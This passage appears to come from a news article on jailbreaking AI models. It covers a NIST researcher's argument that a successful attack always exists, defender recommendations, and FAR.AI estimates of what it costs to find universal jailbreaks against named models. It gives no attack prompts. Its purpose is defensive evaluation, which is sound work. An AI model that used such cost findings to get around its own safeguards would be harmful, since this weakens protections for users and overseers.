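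Even if the conclusion is right, it means only that a successful attack exists. The attack could be one in 50 or one in a trillion, and the proof gives no method for finding it. Vassilev acknowledges the lack of a method and sees it as an opportunity for defenders. In a statement from NIST, he describes the goal as making new attacks take more resources to find than attackers have. He recommends constant red teaming, regular updates to the guardrails, and plans to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

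FAR.AI's results suggest that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far from that goal in July 2026, since almost anyone can afford $58 or $278. It is unclear whether Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol met it. Many criminal groups could afford $14,200, but the true cost may be much higher. To establish a higher minimum cost, a tester who pays the same price per attack as the attacker has to spend about three times that minimum without finding a jailbreak. This is because, if n attacks all fail, the rule of three puts the average search at no less than n ÷ 3 attacks. Showing that a universal jailbreak costs at least $1 million on average would therefore take about $3 million, and the result would apply only to attackers who search in the same way.
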